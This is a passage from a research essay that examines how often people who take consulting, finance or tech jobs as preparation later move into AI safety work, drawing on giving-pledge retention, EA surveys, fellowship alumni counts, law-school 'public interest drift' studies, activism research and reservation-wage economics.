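With only six people, the true share of those who hadn't replied who gave nothing could be anywhere from 54% to 100%, assuming the six were a random selection. Whitfield argues that it is probably near the top of that range, because anyone who had given would be more willing to say so. If both groups gave at the same rate, the chance of such a large difference between the two surveys would be under 1% by a standard test.

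However, that result depends on leaving out two other replies. One person had donated but didn't know how much of it went to charities that would count as highly effective. The other had given to such charities "to the best of [their] knowledge". Neither gave a figure. If both counted as donors, six out of eight people in the follow-up would have given nothing, and the chance of seeing such a large difference would rise to about 13%. The follow-up is good evidence that the first survey was too optimistic, but it can't show by how much.

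### How many pledgers gave in 2023?

Whitfield estimates that about 40% of active pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. Among people who had pledged before that year, 35% recorded a gift. About a tenth of the other 65% answered the first survey, and slightly over half of those who answered had given. If nobody else in that group gave, about 5% of non-recorders were donors, or roughly 3% of all pledgers. Adding this to the 35% gives 38%, which rounds to about 40%.

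The next paragraph of the evaluation reverses this, saying the implication is that 40% of pledgers may *not* be giving, when by Whitfield's own arithmetic about 60% weren't.

The answer changes a lot with the assumption about non-recorders who ignored the first survey:

| Share of them who gave in 2023 | Share of all pledgers who gave |
|---|---|
| None, as Whitfield assumes | 39% |
| A quarter, counting both unclear replies as donors | 53% |
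| 58%, the same as those who answered the first survey | 73% |

The first row is probably closer to the truth than the last, for the reason Whitfield gives. All three rows count everyone with a recorded gift as having given, which is doubtful because of the problem with recurring donations. They also include people who gave any amount. The share who gave 10% of their income must be lower, unless many people gave generously to charities that Whitfield didn't count.

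People who gave nothing in 2023 haven't necessarily abandoned the pledge. Most of those who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had lacked income, and someone with no income owes nothing under a promise to give 10% of it. But Whitfield suspects that people who still intend to keep the pledge were more likely to answer, and that a meaningful share of those who didn't answer may have given up on it. Those who still mean to give may also keep postponing it, as the Maya with the expensive flat always plans to apply next year.

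### The 2026 update

Newer data suggest that the 2025 curve overestimates how many people keep giving. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) reports that people stop faster than the earlier model estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. The second finding partly restores the pattern from the 2020–2022 evaluation. The two changes roughly cancel out in money, so the estimate of lifetime giving is still about $100,000 per pledger, including an allowance for unrecorded gifts.

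In the update, people who had first taken a Trial Pledge, a promise to give for a limited period, were much more likely to keep the 10% Pledge. This may also be sorting. About one Trial Pledge in ten leads to a 10% Pledge, so most of the people who didn't enjoy giving may have dropped out before taking the lifelong pledge.

### What pledges can tell us about careers

Keeping a giving pledge differs from changing careers, so the 29% is not an estimate of the chance that a consultant will move to AI safety. A pledger has to give money every year, and can miss a year and start again. Someone like Maya has to make one large change, and she can fail only once the date she set has passed. She could spend four years at the firm as planned and then stay for another thirty, so the steep early drop in the pledge records doesn't mean that people are most likely to give up their plans in the first two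 years of an outside job. Maya also needs an employer to hire her, whereas a pledger needs nobody's permission to donate.

A well-paid job may affect the two promises in opposite ways. Income was the strongest predictor of keeping the pledge in Wildeford's data. People who chose a job in order to donate part of their pay kept the pledge more often than people working directly for charities or in research, and employees of for-profit companies kept it more often than government employees. Wildeford warned that the more committed people may also have chosen different jobs. But on these figures, Maya the manager is more likely to keep giving 10% than Maya the civil servant, even though the civil servant is doing the work they both planned to do.

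The pledge records are more useful as a warning that many people can fail to keep a sincere promise, and that researchers can easily miss them. Even on the most generous assumption in the table above, about a quarter of pledgers gave nothing to highly effective charities in 2023. Taken at face value, Giving What We Can's first survey would have suggested that 73% of pledgers were giving, but only six more replies lowered its estimate to about 40%. The same warning applies to any survey of people who planned to change careers.

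## How many people who prepare elsewhere later work on AI safety?

Nobody seems to have published an answer to this question. The closest substitutes are surveys of career plans, 80,000 Hours' records of people who changed their plans, and alumni counts from AI safety training programmes. The best of these, from a 2022 course, implies that at least 28% of the people who wanted to enter the field had done so about two years later. But those people had applied for a course on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which someone losing interest in AI safety while working as a consultant wouldn't do.

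### Career plans in the EA Survey

The EA Survey has asked about careers in several years, but the questions have changed. In 2019 respondents chose the career paths they planned to follow. In 2020 Rethink Priorities asked about current careers instead, and the most common answers among its 2,166 respondents were building flexible career capital and still deciding. Students account for much of this result. Non-students were spread almost evenly across types of career, and when asked separately, they leaned only slightly towards building career capital over having an impact in the next couple of years.

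In 2022 the survey question was changed to cover respondents' main career strategy for having an impact. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reports that 20.6% chose research, 19.6% were still deciding and 10.2% were earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate part of the pay. The 26% who were building skills in 2024 come from a question that was new that year, so there is no earlier figure to show whether that share has risen or fallen.

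The strategy question appeared in both 2022 and 2024. The share still deciding fell from 19.6% to 14%, and the share earning to give rose from 10.2% to 15%. These changes do not show that undecided people settled into well-paid jobs, because the two samples differed. The 2024 sample was much smaller, so if nearly everyone answered the question, the number of people earning to give fell from about 365 to about 312 even though their share rose. The 2024 respondents were also older and included fewer students, which would lower the share still deciding even if no individual had made up their mind.

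Even if the share stayed at 26%, people could still be moving out of skill-building. In a community of 1,000, the number building skills would stay at 260 if 65 people started each year and stopped after four years, if 26 started each year and stopped after ten, or if the same 260 people never stopped. Those who stop may have started impact-focused work or left EA, since both would take them out of the count.

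Tracking the same people over time would help answer this question. The survey team can match about 730 people's responses from 2022 and 2024, and has used these matches to see whose political views changed. It could do the same for careers, but the skills question is too new for that comparison, and the team can't match most of the 2022 respondents.

The 2019 survey has a figure that looks more like a success rate. Rethink Charity, which ran the survey that year, found 887 people who had applied for a job at an EA organisation or planned a career at one. Of these, 280 (32%) worked at one or had in the past, and 607 never had. Two problems make 32% too low as a success rate. Someone who had made the plan a month earlier counts the same as someone who had been trying for five years, and the 280 leave out people who found useful work elsewhere, like Maya the civil servant. A third problem makes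 it too high, because the 887 leave out anyone who once planned to work at an EA organisation but dropped the idea without applying.

### People who told 80,000 Hours that their plans had changed

By December 2013, 80,000 Hours had collected 107 "significant plan changes". Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* defines a change as significant if it shifts someone's confidence in a career option, cause or mission by at least 20 percentage points and they credit 80,000 Hours with it. A shift from a 55% to a 75% chance of attending medical school is just large enough. These are changes of intention, so someone could be counted without having changed jobs.

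80,000 Hours reported that most of the 107 people who changed their plans had already acted on the new ones. Most of the others hadn't had time, for example because they were still at university. 80,000 Hours found no evidence that many people had abandoned their plans. That is mildly encouraging, but 59 of the 107 changes dated from 2013 itself, and 80,000 Hours listed how long the changes would last as an open question.

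Few of the new plans were relevant to this question. In a random sample of 20 people, 12 had become more likely to earn to give, and only two had decided to put more weight on career capital. Someone who plans to earn to give carries out that plan by taking a job in finance and staying there, but Maya would fail to carry out hers if she stayed.

In *Studies of career change*, 80,000 Hours describes 27 people, 23 of whom it chose as some of the most impressive examples. One of them, Ben Clifford, had given up the idea of teaching and planned to build career capital, then either earn to give or lead an EA organisation. He became director of community at Giving What We Can, and by the time of the write-up he was a software developer at another organisation. A researcher who checked on him during the first job would have recorded a success, but one who checked during the second would have had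 to ask whether he was earning to give, preparing again or doing something else. The list also includes Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in 2024, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student with a job offer from a trading firm.

In 2020, Todd checked a separate group of roughly 27 top-rated changes and found no drop-outs after about two years. Even if this were a random sample, it is small enough that the true two-year drop-out rate could be as high as 13%. It was far from random, because 80,000 Hours gave its top ratings to the changes it thought most valuable. Todd estimated that only about 300 people focused on the long-term future had the ability, dedication and engagement that such changes usually required.

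A list of people who moved into impressive AI safety jobs can't give a return rate, however carefully someone follows it up, because it leaves out everyone else who prepared elsewhere. Suppose 300 people take outside jobs as preparation, and 27 of them later get impressive jobs in AI safety. A careers adviser lists those 27, calls them two years later and finds that all of them are still there. The adviser would get the same result if none of the other 273 had ever moved into AI safety, or if those 27 were the only people who had prepared elsewhere.

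In 2019, 80,000 Hours found that it had overstated its role in people's career changes. Ajeya Cotra, of the funder Coefficient Giving, had gone back to some of the people behind the top changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them gave the organisation a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect by a factor of two, and five changes that once had a top rating failed the new standard.

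The correction was about who deserved credit for inspiring plans to change careers, so it doesn't mean that five people had left their jobs. It does show how much an answer can depend on how hard the interviewer presses, which matters because the 2013 claim about follow-through relied heavily on self-reports to 80,000 Hours.

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had noticed that its career guide was leading some engaged readers to focus on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which it rarely thought were their best options. Those readers fit this question well, but there seems to be no published follow-up of them. More recently, 80,000 Hours reported that it knows of 142 people who found jobs or other placements through its job board in 2024, and it thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. Neither number comes with a count of the people who had hoped to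 find a placement.

### Where the alumni of training programmes work

Several programmes train people for AI safety work and then look up what became of them.

| Source | People counted | Time since the programme | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 course | all 342 admitted | about 2 years | 36% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 (46% replied) | roughly 6 months to 2 years | 78% |
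| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 (response rate not given) | up to about 3 years | 50–80% or more |
| LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | 647 | varies, some still taking part | about 80% |

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives the lowest and most useful figure. It covers all 342 people admitted to the course. BlueDot staff looked through each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They judged that 18 of the 342 had been working on AI safety when they were admitted, and that 123 were now doing so more or less full time.

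BlueDot also had everyone's application form, which asked about career plans. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had wanted to work in it and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 219 people who *didn't* move had also had plans, but the possible range is easy to work out:

| Non-movers who had planned to enter the field | Share of planners who did |
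|---|---|
| None of the 219 | 85 of 85 (100%) |
| Half of them | 85 of about 195 (44%) |
| All of them | 85 of 304 (28%) |

The top row is very unlikely, because some of the people who take a course on AI alignment and then do something else must have hoped to work on alignment. BlueDot could probably replace the table with one number from its own records. It also asked applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, so it could calculate the rate separately for people who came from consulting, finance or technology.

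The 28% could be slightly too low if some people do AI safety work that leaves no trace online. As an estimate of Maya's chances, it is more likely to be too high, because BlueDot's applicants were trying to get into AI safety when they applied, while Maya will have spent four years at the firm by the end of 2030.

MATS, a research fellowship that places roughly 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, has much higher figures. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) summarises its 2024 survey of alumni from the first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (ways of limiting the damage a misaligned system could do), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so the true share doing either kind of work would be 36% if none of the other 85 were doing it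 and 90% if all of them were.

Some jobs are hard to classify. MATS lists three alumni from those programmes who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. One worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The other two worked at the AI company Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of them said the job also involved alignment.

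The MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 is harder to use. Its written summary gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, but its table gives 83–100% depending on the cohort, or about 101 of the 106 people in the table. The table also implies that about 86 of the 106 work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, which looks more like a coding error than a fact about the alumni. About a third of the 106 came from the eighth programme, in summer 2025, so they had only just finished or were still taking part. MATS warns that the survey mostly attracts engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

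In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows so far. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports the same figure for nine fellowships, including MATS, based on 647 LinkedIn profiles. Clay, who calls the result directional, produced it quickly using AI tools and his own judgement of which jobs counted. Two readers commented that it was surprisingly high. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

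The figure is probably too high because it comes from LinkedIn, where someone who has gone back to banking has less reason to list a three-month AI safety fellowship. Clay's data also include people who were still on a fellowship. He hasn't yet studied what share of alumni remain in the field after one, two or three years, though he says the data could answer this.

Selection explains at least part of the gap between 36% and 80%. BlueDot admitted 342 of 450 applicants in 2022, while MATS made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. MATS alumni surveys leave out the other 2,080 or so, who had also applied to do AI safety research.

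ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, has reported mainly on what participants intend to do next. At the end of its sixth course, 23 of 27 participants were applying for full-time technical AI safety jobs or planning to. Four of the 27 had confirmed offers. After the eighth course, in 2026, ARENA reported that six people had confirmed jobs, all offered before the course began, and six more were in hiring processes.

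These results are weak evidence of where people end up, but they would make an excellent start to a study. ARENA has the names of 23 people who stated a plan on a known date. If it contacted all of them two years later, it could calculate an actual success rate, although again only for people who were already trying to get into the field.

None of these programmes reports what its alumni did for a living beforehand. The closest evidence is Clay's finding that only 12.4% of the people in his data had already done another AI safety fellowship. He infers that most come from outside the usual series of fellowships, but these people could equally be former consultants or students who had never had a full-time job.

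### How many people had planned to come?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. That increase of 700 is net of departures, and it doesn't show where the newcomers had worked before or how many others had wanted to join them.

The number of people who want to join the field could be large. In the 2024 EA Survey, 26% of 2,078 respondents, or about 540 people, were building skills to have an impact later. That is half as many people as worked in AI safety the following year. Many of the 540 must have been aiming at other causes, but plenty of people who hope to work on AI safety never fill in an EA survey.

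Suppose that 50 people join AI safety organisations this year from consulting, finance and technology. If they were among 100 people who took jobs in those industries as preparation and were due to move by now, the return rate is 50%, but if they were among 1,000, it is 5%. Research on the 50 alone can't show which rate is correct, because their CVs and answers to an alumni survey would be the same in both cases.

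The 50 may also include people who never planned to come. Marek Duda, whom 80,000 Hours also wrote about, took a job at an investment bank in Mexico City in 2013, mainly because he wanted to be rich. He then came across 80,000 Hours and left for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2014. He wasn't returning to an earlier plan to do impact-focused work. If 10 of the 50 newcomers are like him, the rates fall to 40% and 4%.

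Finally, some people aren't due to move yet. If 600 of the 1,000 don't plan to move until 2030, they haven't failed to return. Assuming the 40 planned arrivals all came from the other 400, the return rate so far is 10%.

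## How often do people return in other professions and movements?

Researchers in a few other fields have recorded what people wanted to do at the start and where they worked years later. AI safety has no such records. The best ones come from American law schools. Many students arrive hoping to represent poor or marginalised clients and then join corporate law firms, a change that researchers call "public interest drift". Very few of the lawyers in these studies moved into public-interest work after starting elsewhere. But the studies didn't record who planned, like Maya, to work at a firm first and move later, so they give only an approximate measure of non-return.

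### The Wisconsin class of 1976

*Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) compares the jobs that University of Wisconsin law students wanted with the jobs they took. In the summer of 1973, just before starting law school, the students answered a questionnaire about the job they would like to have five years after graduating. Researchers wrote to them again in 1985, nine years after most of them had graduated.

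This is closer to a proper study of non-return than any of the EA data. The question specified a date, the follow-up came after it, and 86% of the graduates replied, whether or not they still cared about public-interest work. But only 153 people answered both questionnaires, and the researchers left out non-white students, few of whom had responded to the early rounds.

They counted three kinds of job as public-interest work: legal aid, public defence (representing people accused of crimes who can't afford a lawyer) and nonprofit work. The paper's headline is that over half of the students had expressed some interest in such work and only 13% took it up. But the 13% is a share of all graduates, including those who never wanted a public-interest job. The breakdown by original interest is more useful:

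| Work they wanted before law school | Graduates | First job in public-interest work |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of social reform | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Mainly traditional law, some reform | 13 | 2 (15%) |
| Mainly reform | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Almost only reform | 31 | 8 (26%) |

Of the 68 people with at least some interest, 14 (21%) started in public-interest work. Even in the most interested group, about three-quarters started elsewhere.

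Of the 117 lawyers who began in other kinds of job, only two had moved into public-interest work by 1985. None of the 62 who began in law firms had. Most of the 117 can't be counted as failing to return, because many had never wanted the work. Both of the lawyers who moved came from the group that had most wanted it. About 23 people in that group had started elsewhere, so roughly 9% of them eventually moved (95% interval: 1% to 28%).

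Only 3 of the 17 lawyers who began in public-interest jobs were still in one nine years later. In the keenest group, it was one of eight, or 13%, compared with 9% of those who started elsewhere. With so few people, the difference means nothing, and the study can't show that starting elsewhere did any harm. It does show that few people were doing the work they had described at about 22, whichever way they started.

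Erlanger and his co-authors also point out that public-interest jobs were limited, so some of the people who never took one may have tried. Their definition also excludes anyone who served the same clients from a private practice. In an earlier study, Erlanger found that lawyers who had once worked in a federal legal aid programme were more likely than others to have minority clients and to do social reform work. Those lawyers resemble the Maya who left EA and went to test AI models for the government.

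The best predictor of who took a public-interest job was having joined a student demonstration in college. Among students with some interest in such work, 14 of the 40 who had demonstrated took a public-interest job first, compared with none of the 23 who hadn't. Law school can't have caused that difference, so it is a selection effect. Students who joined a social action programme during law school were also more likely to start in public-interest work (39% against 16%), but only 13 people had joined one, and they may already have been more committed.

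Other figures on law students are more dramatic but less reliable. Robert Granfield's 1992 book on Harvard Law School is the source for the claim that 70% of new students wanted public-interest careers and only 2% of third-year students planned to take one. Erlanger and his co-authors cite the same page of the book, but they describe the 2% as the share who preferred legal aid jobs within a smaller group of students.

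### What changes first

For *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (2018), John Bliss followed 66 students at an elite law school between 2008 and 2014, interviewing them 153 times in all. Thirty-seven said in their first year that they intended to do public-interest work, and later either kept to that plan or switched to a large firm. By the second year, 19 of the 37 were still on course and 18 had accepted internships at large firms, while no student switched from a large firm to public-interest work.

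Bliss chose a school with a strong reputation for public-interest law and easy access to large firms, where he expected drift to be especially visible. The 49% is therefore not an estimate for law students in general, and it is less informative than the sequence of events.

At the start, most of these students had real but vague hopes of doing public-interest work. They admitted their doubts to Bliss but told their classmates they were certain. Most still disapproved of corporate law when they uploaded their CVs to the law firms' hiring programme at the end of the first year, and many described this as a cautious step that committed them to nothing. They then had to explain repeatedly in job interviews why they wanted to work at a firm. Bliss found that students changed their interview answers, and then what they considered their real answers. After accepting an offer, many still talked about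 shame and selling out.

So the students' behaviour changed before their thinking did, as the commenter on Joey Savoie's post had argued. This also fits an analysis Bliss published a year earlier from the same project, in which students drew maps of their identities. In the first year, students who later drifted put being a lawyer near the centre, overlapping with their politics and other parts of their lives. In the second year, they often moved it to the edge and saw the role as temporary.

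Some legal scholars doubt that drift happens at all. They suspect that new students want the money from the beginning and claim altruistic motives because it sounds good. Bliss's interviews suggest that the altruistic motives were real, but they partly support the sceptics' doubts about how strong those motives were. This is a problem for anyone measuring non-return by asking people about their plans in front of other EAs, because people may overstate their commitment. Maya, for example, may have sounded surer than she was when she told her friends that she would leave by 2030.

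Three of the 18 did end up in public-interest work. All three started law school in 2008 and switched after large firms postponed or withdrew their job offers. Perhaps they still held their original goals and returned to them when the easier option disappeared, or perhaps they just needed a job. Either way, they hadn't spent years at a firm first, so their cases are weak evidence about how easy it is to leave one.

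### After a few years at a large firm

The best source on this question is After the JD, a study of more than 5,000 lawyers who joined the profession around 2000. The American Bar Foundation's *After the JD III* (2014) compares where 1,664 of them worked two or three years into their careers with where they worked about a decade later.

Lawyers clearly do leave large firms. Of the 304 who were at firms with more than 250 lawyers in the first survey, only 31% were still at a firm that size in the third. The most common destination was a job as a company's in-house lawyer, which accounted for 25%. Very few went into the jobs that Erlanger and his co-authors would have counted:

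| Workplace in the first survey | Lawyers | Later in legal aid, public defence or a public-interest organisation | Later in a nonprofit or education | Later in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with over 250 lawyers | 304 | 1% | 7% | 11% |
| Firm with 101–250 lawyers | 131 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Legal aid or public defence | 51 | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Public-interest organisation | 23 | 70% | 6% | 10% |

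The lower rows don't show that starting in public-interest work makes people stay in it, because the people who started there presumably wanted that work more than the average lawyer at a large firm did. The top row has the opposite problem, because it includes people who joined a firm intending to make partner.

We can still put a ceiling on the return rate. Suppose that a third of the 304 had once wanted public-interest work, and that everyone who later moved into it came from that third. Then about 3% of that third got to legal aid, public defence or a public-interest organisation. Adding nonprofits and education raises this to 25%, and adding government raises it to 59%. The true rates would be lower, since some who moved had never planned to. Most of the range comes from which jobs are counted, as in the alumni counts for AI safety.

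The American Bar Foundation report's claim that only about 7% of lawyers switched practice settings between the second and third surveys is best ignored. It would suggest that people get stuck by mid-career, but the percentages in the table it comes from add up to roughly 100, so they seem to be each setting's share of all switchers, not the chance that a lawyer switched. The 7% is just 100 divided by the 14 categories. Elsewhere, the report says that more than a third of the lawyers who were at firms of 101–250 lawyers in the second survey had changed settings by the third.

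*The Places You'll Go* (2018), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine *The Practice*, uses the same study to reassure students that they aren't stuck with their first choice. Lawyers can leave their first firm, but they may not get the job they originally wanted. The article says it isn't clear whether all this movement takes lawyers from large firms to public-interest organisations.

The lawyers have an advantage over Maya because their training carries over directly. A public defender and a corporate lawyer hold the same licence, while a consultant may have to learn a new field. But unlike her, most of the lawyers had no date for leaving and no group of friends expecting them to go. A person with a firm plan might do much better than these figures suggest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

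### AI researchers who leave universities

AI researchers' moves from universities to technology companies are closer to AI safety in subject but less similar in structure. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to US employment records and tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. About 70% of those who left universities for industry were still in industry within five years of leaving.

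At most 30% had therefore gone back, and the real figure may be lower if some of the others dropped out of the employment records. Even so, the rate is far higher than in the law studies. One likely reason is that these researchers were returning to a place where they had already worked, so they knew the job and the people who might hire them. Maya has never worked in AI policy, so what this report calls returning would be her first job in the field.

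Two definitions in the study also limit what it can show about people like her. "Industry" means every employer that isn't a university or similar college, so a researcher who left Google for an AI safety nonprofit would still count as in industry. The university group includes PhD students who have published a paper, so some of the people who "left" had probably just finished their degrees and never planned to stay.

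The study does find that researchers' output changed after they moved to industry, which could make returning harder. Three years after the move, their patents had risen more than sixfold, but they were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from colleagues who had moved between universities instead. Universities hire largely on publications, so a researcher who still wants an academic career after three years at a company may have a weaker application. A consultant could have the same problem after spending four years on work that an AI safety employer can't read or doesn't value.

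There is evidence that both selection and opportunity affect who leaves. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to go, so the leavers were unusual before they left. To account for this, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Because the two groups were alike beforehand, the difference is hard to attribute to character or values, and getting noticed by employers was enough to move some people.

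### Churches and vegetarians

Ben West, who produced the one-year retention figure for CEA, also tried to compare EA with other movements. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, spent a day on it and said he wasn't very happy with anything he found. His summary table has circulated anyway, and several of its numbers need correcting:

| Group | Five-year drop-out in West's table | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
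| The 2,000 most engaged EA members (Todd's estimate) | 20% | 20% |
| Highly involved members of megachurch youth groups | 54% | 10–54%, depending on the definition |
| Vegetarians | 14–26% | 53–77% |
| People who signed up for Freedom Summer | 15–51% | 17–42% if they went, 24–78% if they withdrew |

The vegetarian figure is simply a mistake. West started from an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that assesses animal charities, that the average vegetarian lasts between 3.9 and 7.2 years. One reader objected that this couldn't fit with only 14–26% giving up within five years, and suggested something nearer 45%. West replied that he had entered the yearly rates by accident. If people have the same chance of giving up every year, and last L years on average, the share who have given up after five years is

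1 − (1 − 1/L)^5

This gives 53% when L is 7.2 and 77% when L is 3.9. West corrected the numbers in the body of his post, and on those numbers EA's retention is much better than that of vegetarianism. The summary table still has the old numbers, and the summary still describes EA's retention as similar or slightly worse.

The true rate at which vegetarians give up could be even higher. Another reader pointed out that a few people who stay vegetarian for decades raise the average, so the typical person may give up well before 3.9 years.

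The church figure depends on what counts as leaving. It comes from a survey of people aged 18 to 27 who had belonged to youth groups at large Southern Baptist churches. Of those who had been most engaged as teenagers, 42% no longer described themselves as highly involved, which West converted into 54% over five years. But only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement, or about 10% over five years by West's method. The same reader who had caught the vegetarian error thought the 8% better matched what Todd meant by dropping out. West answered that the researchers had found people through church mailing lists and Facebook groups. Someone who had left the church for good was unlikely to see the survey, so the 8% is almost certainly too low.

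We can learn little about careers from vegetarians or churchgoers. Vegetarianism is more like a giving pledge than a change of job. Churchgoing is more interesting because people return to it. West mentions evidence that some of those who stop attending after school come back in their late twenties or thirties. A five-year follow-up would wrongly record them as lost, and it could do the same with a consultant who moves to AI safety at 35.

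### Freedom Summer

In 1964, civil rights organisers recruited volunteers, mostly college students, to spend the summer working unpaid in an area where they faced severe violence. Several of the volunteers died at the hands of murderers. Applicants had to sign up in advance, and some withdrew before the project started. About 20 years later, the sociologist Doug McAdam traced both groups for *The Biographical Consequences of Activism*, and West reports these results:

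| | Volunteers who went | Applicants who withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Active in civil rights at some point in the next five years | 90% | 74% |
| Active in any social movement about 20 years later | 48% | 33% |
| Very involved in the antinuclear movement about 20 years later | 11% | 6% |

West converted each of these figures into a five-year drop-out rate by assuming that people left at a constant rate. Two of his conversions contain small arithmetic errors, which the table above corrects. A larger problem is that the original figures don't measure drop-out. The antinuclear figure, for example, includes people who never joined the movement. West also treats the 90% as the share who stayed for one year, when it covers all five years, and this turns a five-year loss of 10% into one of 41%.

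The comparison between the two columns is much more useful than the conversions. Studies of activists usually compare them with people who never showed any interest, so it's impossible to tell whether taking part changed them. Here, everyone had cared enough to apply for something dangerous. Twenty years later, the people who went were 15 percentage points more likely to be active in a social movement than those who applied but didn't go.

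Some of that gap may still come from differences that existed in June 1964. People who withdrew may have been less committed or more frightened, or their parents may have forbidden them to go. If they were less committed on average, going to the project made less than 15 points of difference. The result is best read as a rough upper limit on how much one intense summer changed people's later lives.

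The right-hand column may matter more for Maya. It covers people who made a plan, told an organisation about it and then didn't carry it out. Even so, three-quarters of them were active in civil rights within the next five years, and a third were active in some movement two decades later. Dropping the plan didn't usually mean giving up the cause. This is limited comfort, because protesting at weekends, unlike a career in AI safety, is compatible with almost any job.

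This is also the easiest of these designs to copy. AI safety fellowship organizers know who accepted a place and who turned one down for a job at a bank or consulting firm. Tracing both groups five years later would cost little, and everyone in the comparison would have been interested enough to apply and good enough to get in.

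## Does higher pay keep people from returning?

Corporate law firms pay far more than legal aid offices, the obvious explanation for why so few of their lawyers later moved into public-interest work. Pay could hold someone like Maya back in three ways, each needing a different remedy. She might compare an offer with her current pay rather than with what she needs (salary anchoring). Her spending might have risen until she can't live on less (a form of lifestyle drift). Or her employer might owe her money that it will pay only if she stays, so leaving looks expensive whenever she considers it.

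### One budget, three obstacles

As an illustration, suppose that in December 2030 Maya earns $180,000 a year at the consulting firm, and an AI policy institute offers her $110,000. If tax takes 30% of either salary, she takes home $126,000 now and would take home $77,000 at the institute.

If Maya still lives much as she did at 23 and spends $50,000 a year, she can easily afford the move. She would have $27,000 left over, enough to give away 10% of her salary and still save. But the offer is 39% below her current salary, and if she turns it down because it feels insultingly low, she is anchoring on what she earns now.

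If she has the expensive flat instead, she spends $85,000 a year. At the institute she would be $8,000 short before donating anything, and keeping the 10% Pledge would cost another $11,000. She would need a salary of about $121,000 to cover her spending, or about $142,000 to keep the pledge as well (ignoring tax relief on donations). She may be willing to earn less, but she can't afford to work at the institute while she keeps the flat.

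Finally, suppose that the firm awards her a $30,000 bonus every January and pays it three years later if she still works there. In December 2030 she is waiting for the bonuses from 2028, 2029 and 2030, so leaving would cost her $90,000. If she waits until February, she will collect the 2028 bonus, but the firm will have awarded her another one, so leaving will still cost her $90,000. Technology companies create the same problem when they pay people partly in shares that they receive over several years.

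Maya will never get all of the $90,000 by waiting, though she may tell herself that she is waiting for it. Another year at the firm would bring her one $30,000 bonus and $70,000 in extra salary, before tax, but she would still lose $90,000 if she left at the end of that year.

### Do people hold out for their old pay?

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they would accept a job. Most of the evidence on it comes from unemployed people. Starting in autumn 2009, Krueger and Mueller (2014, *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*) followed 6,025 people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey. Each week, for up to 24 weeks, they asked each person the lowest wage they would accept if offered a job that day.

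On average, people wanted about as much as they had earned in their last job. Krueger and Mueller compared this with a standard model of job search, in which a person weighs each offer against their benefits and the chance of a better offer. The model implied that people should start out willing to take about 25% less. People also lowered their demands slowly, by between 2.5% and 7% a year. Krueger and Mueller thought many of them either kept misjudging their prospects or anchored on their old pay. Only anchoring would apply to Maya, because she already has an offer and doesn't have to guess what employers will pay.

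Only 10% of the people they contacted took part, and the survey ran during a deep slump. Davis and Krolikowski (2024) ran a similar survey for *Reservation Wages Revisited* in Illinois in 2018 and 2019, when jobs were much easier to find. People there first asked for about 4% less than their old pay, then lowered that by about 0.3% a week. The same kind of model implied that they would start at 25% less than their old pay and come down by 0.6% a week.

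If Maya lost her $180,000 job and behaved like the average person in Illinois, she would first ask for about $173,000. After six months without work, she would still want about $160,000. Even with the model's 25% cut, she would ask for $135,000, well above the institute's offer. So the plan she made at 23 requires her to accept a much larger cut than most people will consider after losing a job.

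However, people often accept less than they say they will. In New Jersey, 44% of those who received an offer below their stated minimum accepted it, and the respondents who found work earned about 90% of their old wage on average. Errors in recorded working hours may explain some of the 44%. But Krueger and Mueller point out that benefits such as a short commute can make up for low pay, and work that someone believes in presumably can too.

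People also seem to know when their old job paid unusually well. Davis and Krolikowski estimated what each person's job would normally have paid, given factors such as education and experience. People who had earned much more than the estimate lowered their pay demands faster, while the quarter who had earned the least relative to it hardly lowered theirs. A consultant who knows that few other employers would pay a 27-year-old so much may find it easier to accept less.

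Extra pay in an old job probably still raises the minimum pay people will accept in a new one. In *Reservation Wages and the Wage Flexibility Puzzle*, Koenig, Manning and Petrongolo (2024) found that job-search models fit British and German data better if people judge offers partly against their past pay. In a 2016 version of the paper, Koenig and colleagues reported that people's minimum pay responds to the premium they earned in previous jobs. This is compatible with the Illinois result. Someone who used to earn $20,000 more than similar workers might now ask for $10,000 more than those workers do, which is still less than the old salary.

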